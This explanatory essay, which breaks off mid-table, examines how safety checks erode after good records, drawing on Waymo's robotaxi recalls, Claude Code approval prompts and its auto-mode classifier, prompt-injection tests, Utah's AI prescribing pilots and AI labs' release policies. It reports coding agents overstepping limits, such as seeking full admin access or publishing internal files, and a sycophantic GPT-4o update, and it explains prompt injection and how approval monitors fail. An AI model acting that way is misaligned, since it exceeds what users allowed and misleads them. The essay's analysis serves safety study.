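Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Bridge designers and NASA had too few failures to calculate a reliable failure rate, but cars crash often enough for Waymo to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, and its rate is much lower. Since 2017 the company has removed its safety drivers, moved into new cities, started carrying passengers on freeways and made its cars drive more assertively.

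### Taking out the safety drivers

A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car and takes over when the car makes a mistake. Waymo began running cars without one in a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona, in 2017, and opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020. That month it published data on 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all of them with a safety driver. When a driver took over, engineers simulated what the car would have done otherwise. They counted 18 real contacts with other vehicles, people or objects, and 29 more in the simulations. By this estimate, the safety drivers prevented about three-fifths of the contacts, though Waymo judged that none of the 47 would have caused severe injuries.

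Waymo estimated how much its safety drivers were contributing before removing them, rather than assuming from a quiet record that they contributed nothing. This is much like testing a beam before letting heavier trucks across it. But 6.1 million miles is too few to say much about deaths, which happen on American roads a little more than once every 100 million miles.

Arizona asked for little more than a written assurance that the cars could obey traffic laws and stop safely if something failed. California required permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles and Public Utilities Commission. In August 2023 the commission let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although city officials had objected that driverless cars got in the way of fire crews.

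### New cities and freeways

According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026. Its fleet had more than doubled in about a year, from an estimated 2,000 cars to 4,488. Waymo says it bases its decision to enter a new city on a process of several steps. These include closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

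Waymo followed a similar sequence on freeways. Its employees began taking driverless freeway rides around Phoenix in January 2024, California's commission approved freeway service that March, and public rides began in November 2025. A year later, Waymo offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

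A freeway looks simpler than a city street because it has no crossings and few pedestrians, but a car at 65 miles an hour has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25. Dangerous situations also come up less often per mile on freeways, so a company can drive a long way without meeting many of them.

### A more assertive driving style

Waymo's early cars were very cautious. Katherine Bindley, a Wall Street Journal reporter interviewed in WHRO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), called them "deferential". During 2025 people noticed the cars making abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns. In San Francisco, a Waymo started to accelerate just after a pedestrian in a crosswalk had walked past the front of it. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director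 at Waymo, confirms that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He calls this "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco" and says cars that are too passive become disruptive.

Passengers did benefit. An extract from the article on the website Human Progress describes a regular rider who used to avoid taking Waymos downtown after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now thinks they manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver.

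Waymo's change to its cars' driving style is the step most like Starbuck and Milliken's fine-tuning. The cars already worked, and caution that had once seemed prudent looked like waste when the company wanted to carry more people through busy streets. Some of that caution may have added no safety, since a car that stops unexpectedly can also cause a crash. Comparing crash rates per mile under the old and new software would help show whether it did, but Ludwick's stated reasons for the change were traffic flow and growth. Regulators had a smaller part in this step than in the others because Waymo made the change through software updates, and California's permits mainly govern where and under what conditions a car may drive.

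### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Starting in September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses but drove on too early.

Waymo explains the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The software had long contained a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car on. The rule had not caused this problem before, and the new prediction method might have been harmless without it. Starbuck and Milliken had warned that changes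 can interact in this way. The filing doesn't mention the assertive driving style, so there is no good evidence that the style caused the violations.

Federal investigators opened a case on 17 October after the media reported that a Waymo in Atlanta had driven around a school bus while children were getting off. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), they noted that the fleet was covering about two million miles a week and inferred that similar incidents had probably happened already. They were right; the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, according to The Robot Report, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

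Waymo sent corrected software to every affected car between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. For driverless cars, a recall usually means a software update. But according to the Austin district, five of its 19 cases came after Waymo had said that an update would solve the problem. The district asked the company to stop running cars while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, a federal official asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

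One later case had a different cause, an error in the human check that Waymo uses as a safeguard when its software is uncertain. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus, and its software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

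In November 2026 the highway regulator opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the 2025 fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports the company's reply that it had received no school-bus citation since March. If that is correct, later changes may have worked better than the original fix.

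### Freeway construction closures

Freeway trouble began within six months of the public opening. The table combines the two recall filings with news accounts of the state's action.

| Dates in 2026 | Entries into closed lanes or zones | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began to return on 25 June |
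| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Waymo updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3, in the Bay Area | California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped using them nationwide |

The Phoenix cars drove past ramp closure signs, and the Bay Area cars in May drove between the cones marking a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software sometimes failed to recognize the roadworks and sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. As with the school buses, the software had put a sensible rule ahead of a more important one. The June update changed those priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

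Another fault had emerged that spring on higher-speed roads, where Waymo's cars could detect a flooded lane and slow down but fail to stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

The software update of 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three Waymo cars drove into a coned-off construction area on Highway 101. The next day, another briefly used the shoulder of Interstate 280 as it tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic.

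California's DMV then restricted Waymo's driverless permits for both testing and commercial service. It called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering sites where people were working, despite earlier corrections. The order covered only California, but by 17 November Waymo had also stopped freeway driving in its other markets, while city service continued.

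On 19 November the company filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways for now while engineers look for a lasting fix. The other concerns police directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's signals until something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the software update for this second recall on 6 November.

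### What an average over past miles can show

Waymo calculates that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance, more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers.

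Waymo chose the method, and Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, advises some caution about it. But an independent comparison also favors Waymo. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in a study covering about 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Even so, only very large errors would erase a gap of this size.

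These figures are good evidence about the kinds of driving that make up most of the miles, but much weaker evidence about a newly opened road type. Suppose 10 million of the 271 million miles were on freeways, and Waymo had 10 injury crashes there, the same number as human drivers would have had. If its freeway driving had been twice as dangerous, the 10 extra crashes would have raised the total from 185 to 195 and lowered the overall reduction only from 82% to 81%. The same problem arises with cities. CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception to the institute's average.

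The safety of a new driving style is hard to judge for a related reason. The software behind the school-bus fault was in wide use for about nine weeks and covered some 18 million miles, less than 7% of the total. At Waymo's average rate, you would expect about 12 injury crashes in that distance. If a new style raised the risk by half, you would expect 18, but even with no change in risk, there would be about a 7% chance of 18 or more. Waymo would need several months of driving to detect an increase of that size from injury crashes alone, and by then it would probably have changed the software again.

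Injury statistics also leave out near misses. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 times its cars entered closed lanes in October and November. But even if each entry had carried a 10% chance of hitting something, there would have been a 31% chance that all 11 ended safely. These entries are better evidence about the risk at freeway roadworks than the company's average injury rate, because they happened at freeway roadworks.

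A safety margin has to cover both known variation and unforeseen failures, and Waymo's record is much stronger evidence about known variation. Shared software makes unforeseen failures more serious, because a faulty release can lead thousands of cars to make the same mistake within weeks, whereas human drivers who illegally pass a school bus do so independently.

### Erosion or planned expansion

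Waymo's removal of its safety drivers was a planned expansion based on fairly good evidence, since the company had estimated what the drivers were preventing. Its first move onto freeways also looks planned. Employees had been riding there for almost two years before the public could, so Waymo was not relying only on its record on city streets. The trouble shows that this testing missed important cases, which is different from reducing a safety margin because nothing had gone wrong.

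The strongest case for erosion is the change in Waymo's driving style. Waymo gave up some caution to carry more people through busy traffic, as fine-tuning predicts. It is unknown whether this reduced the safety margin, or how much past success contributed to the change. Ludwick gave growth as the reason, and reports that Waymo planned to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars suggest that pressure to grow has not eased. A good record probably made assertive driving easier to approve, but no public statement confirms this.

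Waymo has cited its average safety record to reassure people after failures. When it announced the November recalls, a spokesperson told Gizmodo that "the data confirms that we're making roads safer". That is probably true of its driving as a whole, but it does not address the DMV's concern about construction workers on freeways. In the school-bus case, the company's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass buses illegally. Waymo could have used that comparison to excuse the fault, but it issued a recall.

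Waymo also responded to warnings much faster than NASA did. NASA kept flying shuttles while engineers redesigned the booster joint. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the seven entries in May and kept the restriction for five weeks, even though its recall filing mentions no collision. This is evidence against Starbuck and Milliken's claim that only a serious failure stops the process. Software makes such pauses easier, because a company can restrict every car at once and later repair the whole fleet in less than two weeks.

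Waymo's repairs were incomplete. Cars kept passing school buses after the 2025 update, and drove into closed lanes after the measures taken in April, June and early November. Each time, Waymo returned to the road because it believed it had fixed the fault, and its tests had not shown otherwise. On California's freeways, the company can no longer decide alone that a fault is fixed. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the state's restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems.

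## Removing human approval: coding agents and AI prescribing

In both AI coding and AI prescribing, the safeguard is a person who must approve an action before it happens. Before Waymo removed its safety drivers, it estimated how many collisions they were preventing. Many programmers who use AI agents made no such estimate before they stopped checking each of the agent's actions. Utah, where AI systems now help prescribe some medicines, has instead written down in advance when doctors may start checking less.

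### Approving fewer steps

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software on someone's computer and can edit or delete files there. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, required the user's approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Users could turn this requirement off for one kind of command or for everything.

Anthropic studied how people used this freedom in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The paper's approval data cover all interactive Claude Code use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The Decoder reports the main figures.

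| Users | Sessions in which every action ran without approval | Work steps the user interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| New | About 20% | About 5% |
| Experienced (about 750 sessions for the approval figure) | More than 40% | About 9% |

To reach 750 sessions by February 2026, a user in this group had to start about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent run from the beginning, so part of the rise could reflect which users stayed. Anthropic adds that part of it may come from people changing the default settings to give the agent more independence as they get to know it. It still interprets the rise as "a steady accumulation of trust".

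The agent's longest uninterrupted runs also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to a summary that CFA UK reposted. They lengthened smoothly instead of jumping when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that better models were not the only reason.

### Complacency or closer watching

Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise the agent but have changed how they do it. Someone who approves each step rarely needs to interrupt, whereas someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong.

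The interruption rate only weakly supports that, because people also interrupt an agent that is slow or has misunderstood the task. Watching an agent protects only against harm that happens slowly enough for someone to stop it. You can stop an agent halfway through rewriting a program, but a command that deletes a database may finish before you have read it.

The approval prompt comes before the action, but it helps only if people read it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That rate alone is little evidence of inattention, since most commands are harmless. Users also reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently read some of what it shows them.

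A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

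This looks like complacency, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with. The experiment also can't separate the effect of growing tired of harmless prompts from the effect of learning that prompts are harmless, and only the second is success-driven erosion.

The testers had less at stake than programmers working on their own code, but real users have also given up a lot of protection. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Most of these rules allow anything written in a particular programming language, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing any command. Users who write such a rule probably want to save a few clicks with a familiar tool, and may not realize how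 much else it permits.

### An automated check instead of a prompt

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. A separate AI classifier now checks each action and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

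Anthropic ran the classifier on the same dangerous commands it had shown the testers.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone stopped 937 commands, or 89.0%. The classifier and the human prompt together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. By these figures, the prompt had become almost useless as a second layer of protection, and replacing it with the classifier made users much safer. The decision resembles the last change to the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge, when engineers removed trusses after they had a tested replacement.

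Anthropic was testing its own product, though, and it benefits when agents work without stopping. It reports that auto-mode users at business customers complete about 25% more code changes. The reviewers in its comparison had also already been worn down by dozens of trivial questions. Their willingness to reject plans suggests that people might do better if the agent asked them only about the few actions that matter. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

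Data from real sessions show a difference in the same direction as the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are harder to interpret than the experiment because users had often chosen their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

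### Rehberger's argument about missing attacks

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Diane Vaughan's term to this trend in an essay called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. His main concern was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and an agent reads and follows them. As quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Rehberger argued that companies let AI systems take important actions based on unreliable output. Because this usually goes well, they relax or remove human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time", and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

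Willison (2025) had been worrying about the same thing, and asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection until an attack caused enough economic harm to make headlines.

A record without failures is even weaker evidence that an agent is secure against attackers than that a bridge is safe, because attackers look for weak points and trucks don't. A year without a successful attack may mean that the agent is secure, or only that nobody has tried very hard to attack it. If companies respond by giving the agent more passwords and more money to handle, attackers will have more reason to try.

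Later tests support Rehberger's warning. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each, on agents available in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which people were using every day, fell to 5.83% of the attacks (about one in 17) with its automated reviewer switched on, and to 19.03% when the agent had full access. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer, which could change the result.

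None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is the kind of evidence Rehberger found missing, because someone had tried to break the system.

Agents can also cause trouble without an attacker, and Anthropic describes three cases inside the company. One agent tried to publish a report on a public website after failing to upload it to an internal drive. Another tried to shut down programs in a way that would have destroyed unfinished AI training on hundreds of processors. A third was asked to arrange read-only access to billing and tried to get full administrative control. The classifier stopped all three. In Dillon's terms, Anthropic presents these as resilient near misses, in which the system coped. They could equally count as vulnerable near misses, since agents doing routine work tried to do things nobody wanted.

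Rehberger's explanation fits users' behavior better than it fits Anthropic's decision to change the default. Users gradually gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience, but Anthropic had comparative tests and a commercial reason to stop interrupting its customers.

### Utah's written stages

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, started a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients pay $4.99, answer health questions and upload photographs of their face. The system can prescribe only a few creams and gels for mild to moderate acne, and it must either refer to a human or turn away anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. Prescribing normally requires a state licence, so Utah agreed to relax its rules for the pilot.

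*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

The state's own *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, describes rules that are stricter in some respects. Two physicians must independently approve each prescription in the first stage. The company can apply to move on only if the physicians and the AI agree at least 95% of the time and the system has never missed a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that bars it from prescribing. The final stage requires a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases. A severe adverse event at any stage brings back full physician review.

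Utah has also approved three pilots, run by Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI, in which AI renews prescriptions that a clinician first wrote. Doctronic's pilot went live in January 2026 and covers about 190 common drugs. Legion's covers psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. None of the pilots may renew controlled substances. The table compares Doctronic's and Legion's stages with Nolla's. It draws on the state's documents, Bruce's account and Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

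| Pilot | Physician approves first | Physician reviews afterwards | Later checks | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | 250, at first in total and now in each drug group | Next 1,000 | Random sample | Benchmarks in its agreement |
| Legion, renewals | 250 | Next 1,000 | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla, new prescriptions | 100 | Up to the 500th | Weekly or monthly sample | At least 95% |

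Utah's plan nearly fits the definition of success-driven erosion, because good results are the stated reason for checking less. But its standard for a good result is stricter than NASA's, which counted a shuttle flight as a success if the crew came home. In Utah's first stage, a prescription counts as a success only if a physician has reviewed it and agreed. This is closer to the method of the engineers who measured how far a timber beam sagged. The state also chose the conditions before seeing the results, which makes it harder to reinterpret a bad result as acceptable.

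Nolla's system faces fewer early checks and a lower agreement threshold than Legion's, even though the state says that starting a new treatment carries more clinical responsibility than renewing one. The uneventful start of the renewal pilots may have reassured the state. But the difference could instead reflect the drugs involved, because a poorly chosen acne cream usually does less harm than a badly managed antidepressant. Nolla also needs two physicians to approve each early prescription.

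### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) thought even renewals were too risky. In a letter of 20 April 2026, it recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately and complained that it had learned of the pilot only after the system was live. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which someone has to look for side effects and new drug interactions and check that the medicine still works. Without this review, patients can spend months or years on the wrong treatment.

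The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer about the first stage, but the board was also worried about what would happen when the reviews stopped.

The state responded to the objection by setting up a working group with the board, whereas Robert Douglas's objection at Quebec had been ignored. It also changed the Doctronic agreement so that each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can leave the first stage, and removed two drugs from the list. The state doesn't say whether the board's letter prompted these changes, but they strengthened the safeguard while the pilot's safety record was still good. Three months after launch, the Utah Office of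 Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents.

### Doctronic's early results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarizes the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

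The 97% figure is generous. A second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but the cases the first physician approved don't seem to have received one. Both physicians were Doctronic's own reviewers and relied on information the AI had gathered. The state has started an independent check.

The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Physicians thought it was "overly cautious" in 31% of the clinical cases it passed to them, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would be what Starbuck and Milliken call fine-tuning. It may be justified, since physicians examined the cases and judged the caution unnecessary. But a system adjusted to refuse less often will approve some renewals that the old one would have declined, and the old one's record does not cover those approvals.

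### What a run of correct prescriptions can show

Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in a fraction *p* of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The probability of no mistakes in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a perfect record leaves reasonably plausible, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

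*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound. If the true error rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of a perfect record would be less than about 5%.

| Cases without an error | Upper bound on error rate | Errors in 10,000 prescriptions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |

A hundred perfect prescriptions would therefore be decent evidence that Nolla's system is not terrible. Five hundred would be much stronger evidence, but would not rule out rare, serious harm. If the system seriously harmed 1 patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that none of the first 500 were seriously harmed.

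Nolla would meet Utah's 95% threshold even if physicians disagreed with 5 of its first 100 prescriptions, but the upper bound on the true rate of disagreement would then be about 10%. Some of those disagreements would be matters of preference, since two good doctors may choose different creams for the same patient. The requirement that the system never miss a hard stop matters more for safety, but 100 patients may include very few who should trigger one.

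By the same rule, a programmer who has run 750 agent sessions without a disaster can rule out, with similar confidence, a disaster rate above 0.4% per session. At five sessions a day, the programmer could still have a disaster every 50 days on average.

For the 720 failed attacks on Claude, the rule gives a bound of about 0.4%. But these were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, and an attack that fails once will probably fail again. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises the bound to about 4%. Even this bound applies only to attacks like the ones tested, and a real attacker could invent others.

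### When the bound no longer holds

The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If physicians notice only half, the bound doubles, to 6% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 500. If they noticed as few as Anthropic's testers did, it would be about 22% after 100 and 4.4% after 500. Physicians who review one patient at a time should do far better than that, and having two review each case should help. If each independently caught half of all errors, together they would catch three-quarters. But both can miss an error for the same reason, such as when the AI never asked about an allergy and the record they read doesn't mention one.

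A physician who has agreed with the AI 400 times in a row may also pay less attention to the next case, much as a programmer may after fifty approval prompts. Utah could measure this by adding a few deliberately wrong recommendations to the cases physicians review, as Anthropic did with its testers, and blocking them before they reach a pharmacy.

A new version of the AI also weakens the evidence, as with the Waymo update that led to the school-bus violations. If Nolla or Doctronic updates its system after 500 good prescriptions, those prescriptions came from a different system. The company could recover some of the evidence by running the 500 old cases through the new version and comparing the answers, but this wouldn't test questions that only the new version includes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026)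 requires all parties to sign any amendment to Nolla's approved plan. That should prevent the company from quietly adding new drugs, but an update might change the AI's decisions without changing the plan.

The patients can change too. Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). But deciding what to do about a sore throat is different from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure drug. The pilot's original threshold of 250 renewals had a similar weakness, because if they were spread evenly over 190 drugs, physicians would have seen each drug only once or twice. Even five perfect renewals of one drug leave an upper bound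 of 45% on the error rate, so it made sense for the state to start counting each drug group separately.

Nolla already plans to go beyond its current evidence. The pilot accepts only adults, but Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, told KSL he would like to treat patients from the age of 13 if the data are good. He also said Nolla had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before launch and that the pilot was "just a chance to do it live". Good results in adults would be some evidence about teenagers, but physicians should restart their reviews with the first teenage patient.

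Some patients may also lie to the system to obtain a drug, and reviewers would learn little about them from the cases of honest patients. An outside team that attacked Doctronic's tool found potential vulnerabilities, although the state concluded that the safeguards greatly limit the danger to ordinary users.

The last stage has to catch any problem that appears after the early reviews end. Suppose Nolla is issuing 1,000 prescriptions a month when an update introduces an error that gives 1 patient in 200 the wrong prescription, or five patients a month. If physicians check a random 10% of cases and recognize every error they see, they have a 41% chance of finding at least one in the first month and a 79% chance within three months.

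## Safeguards on new AI models, 2019 to 2026

Before it had seen any results, Utah set the conditions under which it would check AI prescribers less. The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly set their own conditions for releasing them, and can change those conditions later. Since 2019 they have loosened some safeguards and tightened others, usually with a published explanation. The table lists the main changes at OpenAI and Anthropic, with the reasons given at the time.

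| Date | Change | Effect | Main stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | OpenAI publishes the full GPT-2 model after nine months of holding it back | Looser | Past success, with some better knowledge |
| October 2024 | Anthropic drops a fixed safety buffer and allows more time between tests | Looser | Better knowledge |
| April 2025 | OpenAI reserves the right to lower its requirements if a rival releases a risky model without similar safeguards | Looser, if used | Competition |
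| April 2025 | OpenAI's testers reportedly get days instead of months | Looser | Better methods, according to OpenAI |
| May 2025 | OpenAI lets concerns about a model's behavior block a launch | Tighter | A failed update |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows the range of thieves its security must stop | Looser | Better knowledge |
| May 2025 | Anthropic switches on stronger protections against misuse and theft | Tighter | Rising capability |
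| October 2025 | OpenAI's chief executive promises to relax ChatGPT's restrictions | Looser, partly shelved | Better tools |
| February 2026 | Anthropic gives up its implied promise to pause and adds public risk reports | Looser for future models | Competition |
| April 2026 | Anthropic limits its first Mythos model to selected organizations | Tighter | Rising capability |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training and pauses releases | Tighter | Rising capability |

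GPT-2 is the only model for which a lack of past incidents was the main stated reason for relaxing safeguards. But companies choose which reasons to publish, and a good record can reassure their staff even if no announcement mentions it.

### GPT-2 and gradual release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use larger ones to produce spam and fake news. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

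OpenAI's decision to release the largest version partly fits the definition of success-driven erosion, since a reason for it was that the smaller versions had caused little apparent trouble. But OpenAI had other evidence too. Outside researchers had measured how credible readers found the text, and the full model scored only slightly higher than the version before it. Two graduate students had also published their own copy of the full-size model in August, so withholding the original no longer protected much. The main risk was that a mistake would be permanent, because nobody can recall a published model.

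In March 2025 OpenAI gave a different account of this caution in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company said it had once expected very powerful AI to arrive in a sudden jump, and had therefore treated GPT-2 with more caution than the model's abilities seemed to call for. It now expected a continuous series of systems, and expected to learn from each one how to make the next one safe. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected that the release had been gradual from the start, with lessons shared at each step. He worried that OpenAI would now dismiss concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of danger.

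Brundage had a point, because precautions against a harm that never happens nearly always look excessive afterwards, as the lifeboats do in Petroski's story about the Titanic. Still, gradual release can be a real test if a company decides in advance what it is looking for and what result would make it stop. It becomes much more like fine-tuning safety margins when the company takes the next step just because it has had no bad news.

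### OpenAI's competition clause and shorter tests

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles models that could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall danger.

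The clause is based on the idea that a safeguard does less good when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, not on OpenAI's own record. That may be true of one kind of misuse, but a second unguarded model still gives attackers another tool to try.

The same month, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups were getting only days to test new models, where they had previously had several months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, while OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. Both could be right. But one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities became apparent only two months into testing. Faster tests can replace slow ones when testers already know what to look for, but they are less likely to reveal an unknown failure mode.

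### The GPT-4o update

Two weeks later OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and had to withdraw it within days because it was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank review of how this happened.

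OpenAI trains such a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed the handling of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

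A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 5, while user ratings score them 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 5.8. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5. Nobody has decided to reward flattery, and the user ratings may still help catch bad answers.

Before the launch, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence about the update.

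| Check | What it was meant to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Ability in math, coding and chat, and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | No specific test for sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
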